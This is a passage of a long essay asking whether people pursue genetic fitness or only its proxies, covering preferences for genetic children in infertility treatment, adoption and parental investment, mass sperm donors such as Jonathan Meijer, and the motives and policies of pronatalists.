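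More people thought it crucial that the child be genetically their partner's than that it be genetically their own. This is odd if they wanted to spread their genes, because a partner's genes add nothing to one's own inclusive fitness. Hendriks and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how much their partners care, or may want to keep their partners committed to the family. A partner's commitment could still help a person's genes indirectly, but only if the child is also genetically that person's. It seems simpler to say that they wanted a child together.

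The questionnaire also asked people to rate 30 reasons for wanting a genetic child, which the researchers grouped into categories and scored from 0 to 10. The highest-scoring category, at 6.1, was the wish "to experience a natural process". It included conceiving through sex and having a child who represents the union of both partners. Avoiding legal uncertainty and interference from a donor or birth parent scored 4.4. Passing on one's genes scored 3.5, although this category also included seeing oneself in the child and knowing that one is fertile. Fear of social stigma scored lowest, at 1.0.

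So people wanted a genetic child much more than they wanted to pass on genes as such. We would expect this from agents who pursue proxies for genetic fitness.

The respondents also tended to think they needed a genetic tie for other things they hoped to get from parenthood. About half (49%) thought it was necessary for at least some part of experiencing a child's love, and 47% thought the same about contributing to a child's well-being. By contrast, most of the heterosexual parents interviewed for *‘Doing’ kinship*, who had used donors, considered genes irrelevant to bonding with their children and feeling like a parent. They did care about genes when it came to similarities between father and child, and most wanted the same donor for all their children so that the siblings would be fully related. Some of the men worried about the donor's place in the child's life.

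These parents may have cared less about genes from the start, since they were willing to use a donor. It also wouldn't be surprising if people were bad at predicting whom they will love.

Attitudes to genetic ties differ widely between groups. Hendriks and colleagues cite surveys of the general public in which 35% of Swedes and 78% of Canadians considered a genetic tie important. *Fertility preservation decision making amongst Australian transgender and non-binary adults* found that 34% of the 244 people who answered this question thought it important. The figure was 71% among those who had stored eggs, sperm or other reproductive tissue, and 31% among the rest. People who valued a genetic tie were therefore more likely to have planned for one, though some may have come to value it more after paying for storage.

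### What would they give up for one?

The Belgian respondents did not have to give anything up for their preference. Most had no reason to think they couldn't have a genetic child, and half were still waiting for a diagnosis. The women who did expect difficulties attached less importance to the genetic tie, but there were only about five of them.

*The relative importance of genetic parenthood* (2019) describes an experiment in which 173 Dutch and Belgian patients with severe infertility chose between hypothetical treatments. The treatments differed in price, pregnancy rate, risks to mother and child, whether they cured the infertility, and whether the child would be genetically the patient's own. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much weight people give each feature and how much of one they would give up for another, including for genetic parenthood.

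Whether a treatment led to a genetic child had no detectable effect on the patients' choices. The estimates imply that they would switch to a treatment without a genetic tie in return for any one of the following:

- a pregnancy rate 18% higher
- a price €3,500 lower
- a risk to the child's health 3.6% lower
- a risk of cancer for the mother 2.7% lower

These numbers are imprecise because the effect of genetic parenthood was too small to detect, but they fit the results of similar experiments. *Driving factors in treatment decision-making of patients seeking medical assistance for infertility*, a review of such studies, found that patients often cared only slightly more about the pregnancy rate than about safety, and never cared more about it than about the child's health.

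We can use the first exchange to estimate roughly how much an unrelated child is worth to these patients. Let v be the value of an unrelated child as a fraction of the value of a genetic one. Let p be the chance of success with the patient's own eggs or sperm, and q the chance with a donor's. Ignoring costs and risks, the patient should switch to a donor when

v × q > p

If p is 30% and the patient switches once q reaches 48%, v is about 0.6. If p is only 10% and q is 28%, v is about 0.4. These values are only illustrative, because they depend on reading the 18% as percentage points and counting every pregnancy as a birth. But for a woman who wanted only to maximise her inclusive fitness, v would be zero, and she would turn down a donor egg even if it were certain to give her a baby.

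Her husband's genetic interests would be different. Suppose she is 45, with a 5% chance of a baby from her own eggs and a 40% chance from a donor's. If he provides the sperm, switching to donor eggs raises his expected gain eightfold, from 0.05 × 1/2 to 0.4 × 1/2, while hers falls from 0.025 to zero. A couple who cared only about their own genes would therefore disagree about whether to switch. In the Belgian survey, men valued genetic parenthood more than their partners did, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for education. Men and women also gave much the same reasons for wanting it.

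Hypothetical choices probably understate how much the genetic tie matters in practice, because it's easier to accept a donor when the choice isn't real. In the interviews behind *A conceptual framework for patient-centered fertility treatment*, one couple, Danny and Kaye, dismissed any treatment that involved a third party's genetic material. Others preferred their own eggs and sperm but would consider a donor if treatment kept failing. In the opinion paper *‘Genes versus children’*, Kirkman-Brown and Martins (2020) worry that patients with poor chances go through repeated unsuccessful cycles without properly considering donation or adoption. They think advanced techniques make this worse by reinforcing the idea that a genetic link matters.

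Couples who risk passing on a hereditary disease have an unusually good reason to use a donor. *Hereditary diseases and child wish* found that most of them still preferred a child related to both partners. Even those who had decided on adoption, fostering or a donor tended to say they would have preferred a genetic child. However, many at-risk couples could have embryos or a pregnancy tested for the disease, so they didn't have to choose between a related child and a healthy one.

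### Who adopts?

According to Fletcher (2016), about 2% of American children are adopted. An anthropology textbook from Pearson reports more than 100,000 adoptions a year in the United States in the 1990s, including over 10,000 of children from abroad. International adoption has declined steeply since the mid-2000s, as countries that had sent children abroad restricted the practice.

About half of American adoptions in the 1990s were by relatives, so adoption does not always mean caring for a stranger's child. The textbook suggests that many of these adoptions helped mothers who were short of resources.

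Some couples adopt because they are infertile, including those whose treatment has failed. But infertility can't explain every adoption, because about half of adopted children in the United States live in families that also have biological children. Some of those parents may have become infertile after a first child, or conceived unexpectedly after adopting. Others seem to have adopted because they had only sons and wanted a daughter. *Adoption*, an analysis of survey data on 1.1 million American children, found that children with older siblings of only one sex were more likely to be adopted than children with both older brothers and older sisters. Adopted girls were also more likely than adopted boys to have older brothers but no older sisters.

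The effect on fitness depends on what the parents would have done otherwise. If a sterile couple adopt a stranger's child, they give up no children of their own, though they may have less time and money to spend on nieces and nephews. Their adoption is close to neutral, so it is weak evidence that planning takes people away from fitness. If a fertile couple adopt instead of having a third child, each of them gives up a child who would have carried half of their genes. The effect is harder to judge for the couple who adopt a daughter after three sons, since they might have stopped at three anyway.

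### Adoption among relatives in Oceania

Adoption is far more common on many Pacific islands than in Europe or the United States, and the adoptive parents are often relatives. In 1980 the anthropologist Joan Silk proposed that kin selection could help explain this. In the simplest version of this idea, adults tend to take in children who share many of their genes, particularly when the move benefits the child. The move might also benefit siblings who stay at home. In Samoan villages, according to the Pearson textbook, people commonly gave up children for adoption so that they had fewer people to feed.

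Other anthropologists have put more emphasis on childlessness. Damas (1983), in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines*, reviews studies of several Micronesian islands. One researcher stressed the role of sterility in Chuuk lagoon. Another found that people on Namoluk adopted more often even though they were more fertile, and argued that adoption there expressed something basic about how kin treat each other. A third study, on Kosrae, found that both sterility and kinship were important. Damas himself found that adoption on Pingelap clearly responded to the rate of childlessness.

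These explanations are largely compatible. The arithmetic for the orphaned niece implies that taking in a relative's child lowers a fertile adult's genetic fitness but raises that of a childless adult, who forgoes fewer children by doing so. Kin selection would therefore predict more adoption where more people are childless, but so would a plain desire for a child to raise. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether childless adults pass over unrelated children who need a home just as badly, and if so, whether this is only because relatives are the people who will give them a child.

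Some anthropologists would object to the whole comparison. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology recounts David Schneider's argument that Western scholars imposed their own idea of kinship, based on blood, on people who may not share it. Vern Carroll had similar doubts about using the word "adoption" for Pacific customs that only partly resemble the Western one. The objection matters for claims about motive, because islanders who think people create kinship by feeding and raising a child are not adopting to help their blood relatives. It matters less for the kin selection account, which requires only that people tend to take in related children, whether or not they think about relatedness.

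### Do parents invest less in adopted children?

If parental love depended on shared genes, adoptive parents should give their children less than genetic parents do. The treatment of stepchildren seems to support this, because they suffer abuse, neglect and murder at higher rates than children who live with both genetic parents. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson explained this pattern by kin selection. Gibson (2009) points out that, on a strict reading of the theory, adopted children should fare even worse, because a stepchild is related to one parent in the household while an adopted child may be related to neither.

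*Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (Hamilton, Cheng and Powell, 2007) compared families using a large American survey of children in kindergarten and first grade. It found that families with two adoptive parents invested more in their children than every other type of family, including those with two biological parents. But adoptive parents may be richer and keener on parenthood than the average parent, because adoption is often expensive, agencies screen applicants, and people who adopt through an agency do so deliberately. These differences could hide a preference for genetic children.

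Gibson got around this problem by studying American households with at least one adopted and one genetic child, so he could compare how the same parents treated each. The parents had invested more in the adopted child, especially in education and personal matters, although Gibson had expected them to favour the genetic one. The adopted children nevertheless completed fewer years of school, were more likely to divorce, and were more likely to have been arrested or to have needed treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems. Gibson concluded that the parents gave more to the adopted child because that child needed more help, not because they loved that child more.

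The blogger Pontikos (2009), in *parental investment on adopted children*, offers three possible reasons for these worse outcomes. The children may have had bad experiences before adoption, or inherited a higher risk of such problems from their birth parents. Genetic differences between parents and child may also make their relationship more difficult. Only the last reason would suggest that something is missing from the adoptive relationship itself.

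Later researchers also compared siblings in the same family, and their results were less favorable to adoptive parents. In time-use diaries covering 1,152 American children, parents spent less time each day with adopted children than with biological ones, including less one-on-one time. In a larger sample of about 35,000 children, parents treated siblings equally in 90% of cases when deciding whether to pay for private school. When they paid for one child but not another, the adopted child was less likely to be the one who went.

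It is hard to say which result is closer to the truth. The diaries record what parents did on a particular day, and private schooling is only one kind of spending. Neither would capture paying for therapy or helping a grown child out of trouble, where a greater need would be more visible. But help in a crisis is not quite the same as affection, and parents who respond to need might still enjoy the other child's company more. Either way, the differences are fairly small compared with what all these parents do for a child who carries none of their genes.

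Gibson argues that adopted children and stepchildren fare so differently because the adults raising them have different motives. A stepparent usually enters the family because of the other parent, so care for the stepchild is partly a way to keep a mate. Adoptive parents usually adopt because they want to be parents, often after trying for a long time. If this is right, the risk to stepchildren comes less from not sharing a stepparent's genes than from living with an adult who did not particularly want a child.

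Adoption can also disadvantage the genetic children in the family. Fletcher found that boys from low-income families completed less education if they had an adopted sibling, while boys from richer families did not. The effect was larger when the two children were close in age, and smaller for girls. Perhaps poorer parents had to divide a fixed amount of money or attention, in which case adopting reduced their investment in their genetic children. However, less schooling doesn't necessarily mean fewer grandchildren.

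### A genetic child first, but still a child

Most infertile people first want a child genetically related to both partners. If this fails, many will consider a child related to only one of them, or to neither, but a substantial minority would rather have no child. Someone who cared only about passing on genes would rank the options differently, with a surrogate birth equal to an ordinary one, a sister's egg second best, and an unrelated child worthless. A person who wanted only to raise a child would take whichever route was quickest and safest.

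Real preferences are somewhere in between, and the desire for a genetic child seems to be mostly a desire for a particular kind of family. This makes sense if the mechanisms behind parental care rely on cues that accompanied relatedness in the past, such as pregnancy, resemblance and closeness from infancy. Having a baby from a donor's egg can provide both pregnancy and closeness from infancy, while adopting a child at birth provides only the closeness. Many other primates can also become attached to an infant that isn't theirs, and a hen will raise ducklings if someone swaps her eggs. Bonding therefore doesn't require planning, but people do need to plan to get through the years of clinics, contracts and waiting lists that come before it.

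In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the essayist dynomight treats parenting as one of several proxies for fitness, which he calls subgoals. He gives modern people seven out of ten for how strongly they still pursue it, a number he admits he made up. The score is high because many people freeze eggs, endure difficult treatments or adopt at great expense, but it isn't higher because birth rates are falling. He groups IVF with adoption, which is reasonable when measuring the desire to be a parent, though the two differ greatly in whether they pass on a person's genes.

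He contrasts this with donating eggs and sperm, the same missed opportunity that a commenter raised against the "Pretty Good" post. Clinics are short of donors, even though other people pay for the child's upbringing. Donors pass on their genes without having to raise a child, and adoptive parents do the opposite. Couples will spend years trying to adopt, while few men take the trouble to visit a sperm bank. If people mainly wanted gene copies, they would queue to donate and nobody would adopt from strangers.

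People do not seem to want only the feelings that come with parenthood. A commenter on dynomight's essay observes that most of us accept a pill that allows sex without children, but would find it deeply wrong to take one that produced the joys of parenthood without a child. Adoptive parents wanted a child to bring up and have one, so adoption is not a substitute in the way that such a pill would be.

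## Has anyone planned to have as many descendants as possible?

A man who cared only about spreading his genes would have no reason to adopt a stranger's child, and he might not raise any children at all. He would choose whatever method gave him the most children for his time and money. Today that is probably sperm donation, since other people put in nearly all the time and money the children require. dynomight concludes that anyone who wanted as many copies of their genes as possible should give up friends, sex and jobs and devote themselves entirely to donating. A woman with the same aim would find it harder, since donating eggs is more demanding and surrogates are expensive.

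### A gain of 10,000%

The commenter who brought up sperm donation under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* also estimated that nearly all men are passing up an increase in fitness of more than 10,000% by not donating. A man can have hundreds of children through donation with little effort beyond travel, while most men have one or two. For comparison, the commenter cites lactase persistence, the inherited ability to digest milk as an adult. It spread with an advantage of about 5%, which the commenter describes as the largest ever found in human evolution.

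The arithmetic is roughly right. A man with 200 children instead of two has 100 times as many, which is a gain of 9,900%. A 5% advantage means that people with the gene leave 1.05 copies for every copy that others leave. At that rate, the gene takes about 94 generations, or well over 2,000 years, to increase a hundredfold relative to the alternative version. But the 5% is an average over everyone who carried the gene, while the 10,000% is for one man in one generation, and his children may not become donors themselves.

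The commenter adds that a man could persuade his relatives to donate, which would be worth another 5,000% for a brother or father and 2,500% for a cousin. The first number is correct, because a brother's donor children are the man's nieces and nephews, and their relatedness to him is 1/4, half that of his own children. But a first cousin's children have a relatedness of 1/16, so the second number should be about 1,250%.

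Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that sperm and egg banks pay donors instead of charging them, and that people compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate. They add that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

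The payments are good evidence that the typical man doesn't badly want copies of his genes, but they are weak evidence about the keenest donors, who can take the money too. The point about tyrants is harder to check because Yudkowsky and Soares give no count, but it is still useful because a tyrant had plenty of money and no regulator to stop him. A ruler who did have hundreds of children might also have wanted sex or prestige.

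### Could an ordinary man do it?

Some readers of these arguments reply that sperm banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, which is about right. The University of Sheffield's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors* describes a study of over 11,700 men who applied to Cryos International, the world's largest sperm bank. Only 3.8% had samples released for treatment (about 6.5% in Denmark and 1% in the United States). California Cryobank's *Sperm Donor Qualification Process* gives the company's own rate as below 1%.

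However, more than half of the Cryos applicants dropped out of their own accord, which a man determined to spread his genes would not do. According to a notice about the same study from the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, the bank rejected about 17% of applicants because they had a health problem or carried a genetic disease, 12% because they failed a lifestyle questionnaire, and 11% because their sperm quality was too low. Together with the 3.8% who were accepted, these men make up about 44% of applicants, so roughly one in twelve of those who did not drop out succeeded.

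Many countries also limit how many children one donor may have. The Dutch limit is 25 children by 12 women, according to The Washington Times (2023). Suppose that every accepted donor reaches it. A man who applies to one bank and sees the process through can then expect

1/12 × 25 ≈ 2 extra children

which would double the fitness of a man who otherwise has two. The estimate may be too high, because clients pass over some donors, or too low, because he could apply to several banks. Either way, a gain of about 100% is a hundredth of what the commenter claimed, but it is still about twenty times the advantage of lactase persistence.

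Very few men could have hundreds of donor children, also because too few people want donor sperm. The HFEA counts just over 70,000 births from donor conception in Britain since 1991. If each donor had 200 of those children, about 350 donors would account for all of them. PavleMiha replied to the commenter that humanity might not survive if everyone pursued this strategy as hard as they could. So it is misleading to say that nearly all men are passing up a gain of 10,000%, since they could not all have it.

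Each man still decides individually, though, and there is currently room for more donors. More than half of newly registered sperm donors in Britain are from abroad. In BioNews' *Just four percent of sperm donor applicants become donors*, Professor Pacey explains that British donors must agree to let the child identify them, and that too few men are willing. In a survey by the charity PET, 64% of the British public said they would consider donating sperm or eggs on those terms, but evidently most of them have not gone further.

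A man can avoid sperm banks by donating privately, but he risks having to pay child support. A woman who hired many surrogates could expect public outrage, and her children might suffer from it too. Even someone who wanted only to copy his genes would have to weigh these drawbacks, and they might well stop him short of 200 children. But they don't explain why so few men apply to a sperm bank even once. Few of those who know the evolutionary argument apply either. In a passage on the economist David Friedman's blog, for example, the writer wonders why he has never donated to a sperm bank and probably never will.

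### Jonathan Meijer

The best-documented mass donor is Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who began donating sperm in 2007. He used at least 11 clinics in the Netherlands, and by 2017 he was known to have 102 children there, about four times the limit for one donor. He was put on a Dutch blacklist that year but continued to donate privately. He had also been donating since 2015 through Cryos, a sperm bank that set no limit and sent sperm to private addresses in other countries.

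In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered Meijer to stop donating sperm. Interaksyon's *Father of hundreds gets sperm donation ban from Dutch court* (2023) reports that the judges put the number of his children at between 500 and 600. They also told him to ask clinics abroad to destroy his semen, except for doses reserved for families who already had a child by him. Meijer's own count is 550. Stichting Donorkind, the Dutch foundation for donor children that brought the case, suspects the true number is much higher, and in a later summons it cites estimates of 3,000. The foundation was suing him at the time, so 550 is the safer number. That is 275 times as many as a man with two children has.

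Meijer lied to prospective parents about how many children he already had, knowing that the number mattered to their choice of donor. A man who wanted as many children as possible would have had good reason to lie, but so would a man who enjoyed being chosen, or one who thought he was helping and the limits were silly.

His later behaviour suggests that he wants more than copies of his genes. *Mass sperm donor taken to court for trying to contact offspring* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reports that the foundation and one of the mothers went back to court to stop him from approaching his children and trying to influence them through his YouTube channel. Contacting his children doesn't give him more of them, and it attracts lawsuits. He seems to want to matter to them, which is closer to what ordinary fathers want, though he has far more children than they do.

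### Wealthy fathers and fertility doctors

According to Longreads, Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram, claims to have helped more than 100 couples conceive by donating sperm. He has also reportedly gone further than Meijer by offering to pay for IVF at a Moscow clinic for eligible women who agree to use his sperm. Sperm banks usually pay donors, and a donor's offer to pay instead is what one would expect from a man who wanted his genes to spread. But Durov presents his donations as help for couples, and Longreads places him among prominent men who respond to falling birth rates by having children themselves.

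Mitsutoki Shigeta, a wealthy Japanese man, had 13 children through surrogates in Thailand. The commenter on the "Pretty Good" post cites him as evidence that even extreme cases fall far short of the maximum. A man who wanted nothing but descendants would live on a few dollars a day and spend the rest of his money on surrogates and on paying women to use his sperm, so he would not stay rich or stop at 13 children. By the same standard, Durov and Elon Musk, who reportedly has at least 14 children, also fall short.

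The choice of surrogacy also hints at a man's motives. A sperm donor pays nothing for each child and may even be paid, while a man who hires a surrogate pays a great deal. A man who cared only about numbers would use up his opportunities to donate first. One who goes straight to surrogates presumably wants children who are legally his, perhaps to raise them or to leave them his business.

Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm had an even better opportunity, with a steady supply of patients and nobody checking. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, its author mentioned one of these doctors as a possible maximizer. Another commenter pointed out that none of them seems to have lobbied or bribed colleagues to use his sperm as well. Nor did any apparently spend his savings on surrogates, although a few million dollars would have paid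 for a dozen. It is also unclear whether any of them entered the profession for this purpose or just took an opportunity that came up.

### Genes, heirs, status or good deeds

Several different aims can lead someone to have an unusual number of children. The table shows how one might tell them apart.

| Aim | When would the person stop? | Does it matter who raises the children? | Would a brother's donor children do? |
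|---|---|---|---|
| Gene copies | Never, while more are affordable | Only if it affects their chances of having children | Yes, at half the value |
| Heirs | When there are enough | Yes | Hardly |
| Status | When ahead of the rivals | Not much, if people know whose they are | No |
| Helping childless people | When nobody needs a donor | Yes, they need good parents | Yes, at full value |

The last column may be the most useful, because it doesn't depend on how much money or energy someone has. A mass donor who never tries to recruit his brother probably wants something other than more copies of his genes.

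Some donors are motivated by helping others, or at least some people argue that they should be. In *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes donation as a form of charity. He believes that higher intelligence makes people healthier and better off, and he asks whether donors could do good by passing it on, which he describes as a question about eugenics. A donor who accepted this argument should be glad to see a more intelligent stranger take his place, but a donor who wanted to spread his own genes would not be.

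Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a handful of people may really care about spreading their genes, but they suspect that some who claim to may just enjoy beating the competition. If medicine one day replaced the DNA in children's cells with something healthier, these people might compete over how many DNA-free children they could have.

In "Deprecated", a woman came close to claiming this aim for herself. She argued that some people do maximize their fitness, in that they choose partners, careers and homes with their future children in mind. During her first pregnancy, she wrote, she began to feel that she was part of a bloodline whose survival mattered more than her own. A commenter replied that someone who had always wanted more copies of her genes would already have cared about her cousins and their children in the same way, though less, so a feeling that arrived with pregnancy looked more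 like ordinary maternal love. The commenter also expected a maximizer to keep looking for new and possibly strange ways to have more descendants, whereas most parents just take the obvious opportunities. She withdrew her claim and added that she wouldn't do everything she could to multiply her genes.

### How rare is it?

According to Stichting Donorkind, Meijer's name was still not public when he went onto the blacklist, and the New York Times published it in 2021. The public knows about the fertility doctors only because someone caught them, and others may have escaped notice. Informal donors can lose count of their own children, and clinics do not always keep good records, so the commenter on the "Pretty Good" post expects that only genetic data in population registers will reveal the true extremes. But the number of donor births limits how many such cases there can be. Even if every donor-conceived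 child born in Britain since 1991 had a biological father with 200 such children, there would be only about 350 of these fathers among tens of millions of men.

The known cases show that a person can spend years trying to have hundreds of children. A person could probably also want copies of their genes for their own sake, but none of these men clearly did, and nearly everyone else shows no interest in it.

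None of this is evidence that planning makes people leave fewer descendants. Meijer had about 550 children instead of a handful because he planned to. A father of two who has never thought of donating sperm is far below the maximum simply because he doesn't want 550 children.

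## What do pronatalists want, and do their efforts produce more children?

Pronatalists care a great deal about how many children strangers have, though someone who wanted only more copies of their own genes would have little reason to. They hold conferences, give interviews and lobby governments to raise birth rates. Many also have large families.

Pronatalists are reacting to a real fall in birth rates. Without migration, a population needs a total fertility rate of about 2.1 to keep its size. The American rate has fallen to a record low of 1.6, as NPR reported in *As birthrates tumble, some progressives say the left needs to offer ideas* (2026).

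Pronatalists want more births but agree on little else. In Brown's *Make America Fertile Again* (2025), the economist Catherine Pakaluk, a Catholic mother of eight, thinks it is hardly fair to call them a movement. She sorts them along two lines. One runs from technology enthusiasts to religious traditionalists, and the other from nationalists, who want only their own kind of babies, to people who favour free movement and want more people of every kind.

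The camps do meet at the Natal Conference, or NatalCon. About 200 people came to the second one in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, and tickets cost around $1,000, according to the BBC's *The influencers who want the world to have more babies*. Frankovich (2026) writes in *Be Fruitful and Engineer* that there have been only two meetings so far, the first in December 2023, and that men far outnumbered women at both.

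### Technology-minded pronatalists

The best-known pronatalists are Malcolm and Simone Collins, a Pennsylvania couple who used to work in Silicon Valley. In 2025 they had four young children and were expecting a fifth. They wanted at least seven, and up to twelve if Simone could carry them. Malcolm told Day and Schwarz, in *The American tech bros and trad wives afraid of 'fertility collapse'*, that children "do not exist for our pleasure", and that by having them we pay the future a debt we owe to the past.

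He also argues that if falling birth rates destroy civilisation, all life will eventually die when the sun consumes the Earth, because only humans could take life to other stars. Simone has had several caesarean sections, and each further one carries a risk. She told the same reporters that dying from a caesarean would be worthwhile, but dying while skydiving, which she used to do, would not, because skydiving made nobody's world better.

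Elon Musk gives a shorter version of the same reason, that civilisation will disappear unless birth rates rise. He says he has a lot of children because he has to practise what he preaches. He also gave $10 million to a research group at the University of Texas that studies population.

Others in this camp are more optimistic and think more people would be good even if no collapse is coming. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, a libertarian with four children, compares new people to immigrants from another realm who will invent things and contribute to the economy.

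Technology-minded pronatalists tend to welcome anything that makes it easier to have children, including IVF, egg freezing and, one day, artificial wombs. But Simone Collins told Mother Jones that IVF won't "move the needle" on birth rates, because it is too expensive and cumbersome. The simulations of French and Dutch women support her conclusion. The births that treatment added in those simulations would close only a small part of the gap between American fertility and the replacement level, which is about 50 children per 100 women.

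### Religious and traditional pronatalists

Many religious pronatalists believe that large families are God's will. Jews and Christians cite the instruction in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply. The Quiverfull movement, found mostly among Protestants in English-speaking countries, takes its name from Psalm 127, which likens children to arrows in a quiver. Frankovich points out that the New Testament offers much less support, and that the Catholic and Orthodox churches also honour celibacy.

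Traditionalists often speak of duty. At NatCon, a nationalist conference held in Jerusalem in October 2026 and unrelated to NatalCon, the political scientist Scott Yenor argued that once people start weighing the pros and cons of having children, the cause is already in trouble. Nir Menussi, an Israeli rabbi, disagreed. According to JNS's *At Jerusalem’s NatCon, Israel offers a lesson in family*, Menussi said that young Israelis marry and have children because they want full, happy lives, and that conservatives should present family as a form of self-fulfilment.

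Some traditionalists are mainly interested in policy. Patrick T. Brown, who works at a conservative think tank, thinks society would be better off if more people had children, and favours measures such as child tax credits. Pakaluk dislikes the pronatalist label because she doesn't think a government should ever set a target for the fertility rate.

Many traditionalists object to IVF because clinics discard embryos, and Pakaluk expects this to keep the two camps from becoming close allies. At NatalCon, though, the disagreement seems to have been rather muted. Robert Bellafiore, a sympathetic attendee who wrote about it for Compact, found that even many people who were otherwise conservative saw little wrong with reproductive technology.

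### Governments and American policy

Governments mostly give economic reasons for wanting more births. As birth rates fall, fewer workers have to support more pensioners. About 21% of people in the European Union are over 65, and by 2050 the share in Italy, Spain and Greece is likely to exceed a third. Singapore, France and Canada offer parents combinations of long leave and cash, while Hungary exempts mothers of four or more children from tax for life.

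In the United States, pronatalists gained influence with Donald Trump's return to office in 2025. Vice President JD Vance said he wanted more babies, and the transportation secretary told his department to favour places with high marriage and birth rates. That spring the White House considered baby bonuses, perks for married people and parents, and lessons on the menstrual cycle, as Axios reported in *The push for women to have more children has a powerful ally* (2025). The Collinses submitted draft executive orders and proposed a medal for mothers of six or more.

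Little of this became law. Besides an order meant to make IVF cheaper, the main result was a July 2025 law that puts $1,000 into a savings account for each American baby born from 2025 to 2028.

The proposals became more ambitious in 2026. In January the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, released Severino's *Saving America by Saving the Family*, whose proposals mostly support traditional families. In July the Institute for Family Studies proposed baby bonuses, more housing and an end to tax rules that penalise marriage. It also proposed Sunday closing laws, an excise tax on internet data and celebrity campaigns, which the libertarian magazine Reason criticised in *Pronatalists Want To Boost Fertility With Blue Laws and Government-Enlisted Fertility Influencers* (2026).

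In September, *Trump administration drafts plan to offer childcare subsidies to married stay-at-home parents* (Stoddard, 2026) described a draft rule, reportedly driven by Vance, that would open a childcare fund of about $12 billion to married couples in which one parent works and the other stays at home. The aid would be worth about $9,000 per child a year, but the rule still needed White House approval and a public comment period, according to English's *Trump Admin Wants To Make Stay-At-Home Parents Raising Their Own Kids A Priority*. The fund currently serves about 870,000 households, 80% of them headed by single working parents. Critics fear that these parents would lose support if the government admits more families without adding money.

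By November, Karoline Leavitt, who had resigned as Trump's press secretary to spend more time with her children, was urging him to help families live on one income. Dobkin reports in *Katie Miller shares bizarre theory for declining US birth rate* that Miller, the wife of a senior Trump aide, was blaming low birth rates on car seat rules. The Collinses had also asked the administration for changes to car seats so that more children fit in a car.

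Few of these ideas come from the left, partly because many progressives find the subject awkward. One exception is Dutta-Gupta's *Freedom to Raise Children*, which favours affordable childcare and housing, paid leave and reproductive healthcare so that people can have the families they want.

### Eugenics, women and nationalism

Critics accuse pronatalists of caring more about who has babies than about how many are born. They direct the charge of eugenics mostly at the technology camp, because the Collinses and others have screened their IVF embryos for predicted health and intelligence. The Hastings Center's *More and “Better” Babies*, by two bioethicists, compares this screening to the Better Babies contests at American fairs in the early 20th century, where judges measured and tested white children and organisers encouraged the winners' parents to have more.

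Malcolm Collins replies that the people who live with the genes decide which ones are good, not the government. He adds that his wife and two of his children are autistic, and that the couple could have selected against autism but did not. His reply answers the fear of state coercion fairly well, although parents make the choice, not the child who will have the genes. It doesn't answer the comparison with the contests, because he has also complained on his podcast that "low-productivity groups" have more children than productive ones. Bellafiore replies that Americans already choose donors with good genes and screen for Down syndrome, so they can't really object to eugenics. But people may accept some of these choices and still object to ranking whole groups.

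Statements by some traditionalists give the clearest support to the charge that pronatalists put pressure on women. Charles Haywood, a businessman who later sponsored NatalCon, told the first conference that society should stigmatise women who have careers. Yenor told Mother Jones that about 70% of Americans should follow a pattern in which men provide and women prioritise the home. The sociologist Ruth Braunstein worries that talk of a crisis can justify emergency measures, which often involve controlling people.

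Brown of the think tank replies that his pronatalism has nothing to do with getting women out of work. Simone Collins argues that only the groups that reproduce will shape the future, so feminists should have more children to avoid one in which women have no choice. But Pakaluk says that wherever she speaks, someone asks whether women should be discouraged from going to college, and that this alarms her.

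Critics see nationalism in pronatalists' reluctance to let immigrants make up for missing births. The demographer Philip Cohen told Day and Schwarz that some pronatalists fear that the wrong kind of people are having all the children. A media critic notes in Truthdig's *What's Behind the 'Baby Bust' Panic* that the American population grew more in 2023–24 than 20 years earlier, despite a much lower birth rate. The opening speaker at NatalCon in 2025 called natalism a "sword and shield" in a war for the West. Hagen also reports in *Who are pronatalists* that the conference's organiser, Kevin Dolan, had used an anonymous account to promote the idea that white men are superior.

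Simone Collins says that people who think this way are white nationalists who merely call themselves pronatalists, and that she wants to preserve many cultures. Dolan questions why young immigrants would want to support old people they have no attachment to. Flanigan avoids the charge by welcoming as many immigrants as the country can take.

So the accusations fit some pronatalists well and others hardly at all. They also rest on a disagreement about facts. Cohen accepts that an ageing population is expensive but does not think a shrinking one is an emergency, and most researchers who study birth rates think the warnings of collapse are exaggerated.

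### Values more than genes

These reasons are about God, civilisation, a debt to ancestors, pensions or happiness, and almost none are about leaving more copies of one's own genes. They are mostly reflective values, although the wish for a happy family life is at least partly a drive.

People's stated reasons can be misleading, but their actions are mostly consistent with them. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 couples, one has five children and the other 999 have two each. The large family accounts for 5 of 2,003 children, or 0.25%. If its parents persuade everyone else to have three, their share falls to 5 of 3,002, or 0.17%. They gain no copies of their genes and face more competition. A gene maximizer would therefore keep quiet about birth rates, but the Collinses invite journalists into their home, and Musk spent $10 million that could have gone to surrogates.

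Screening embryos doesn't increase how many of the parents' genes a child carries either, since all of a couple's embryos are equally related to them. The Collinses care about which traits their children have, which is different from wanting as many copies of their genes as possible.

When Malcolm Collins warned people who ignore birth rates, "We will replace you", he was talking about which societies can motivate their citizens to have children, though the phrase sounds more like genetic competition. At the first NatalCon, the writer Peachy Keenan said she didn't want to market natalism to progressive feminists, and called it good news that fear of climate change would keep liberal women's birth rates low. She distinguished between families by their politics, not by how closely they were related to her.

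Elizabeth Nolan Brown, the journalist who wrote "Make America Fertile Again", applies a similar test to men who harangue young women online about their declining fertility. She notes that these men dislike older mothers almost as much as they dislike childless women, if not more. Someone who wanted more births would be pleased when a woman of 42 had a baby. Brown concludes that these men mainly want women to depend on them.

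A few people may be closer to wanting descendants as such. Musk reportedly texted the mother of one of his children that they would need surrogates to reach "legion-level" before the apocalypse. The Collinses have invented a religion in which they worship their far-future descendants, but they revere these descendants for what they will have become, not for how many genes they share with the couple.

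### Earlier births and more births

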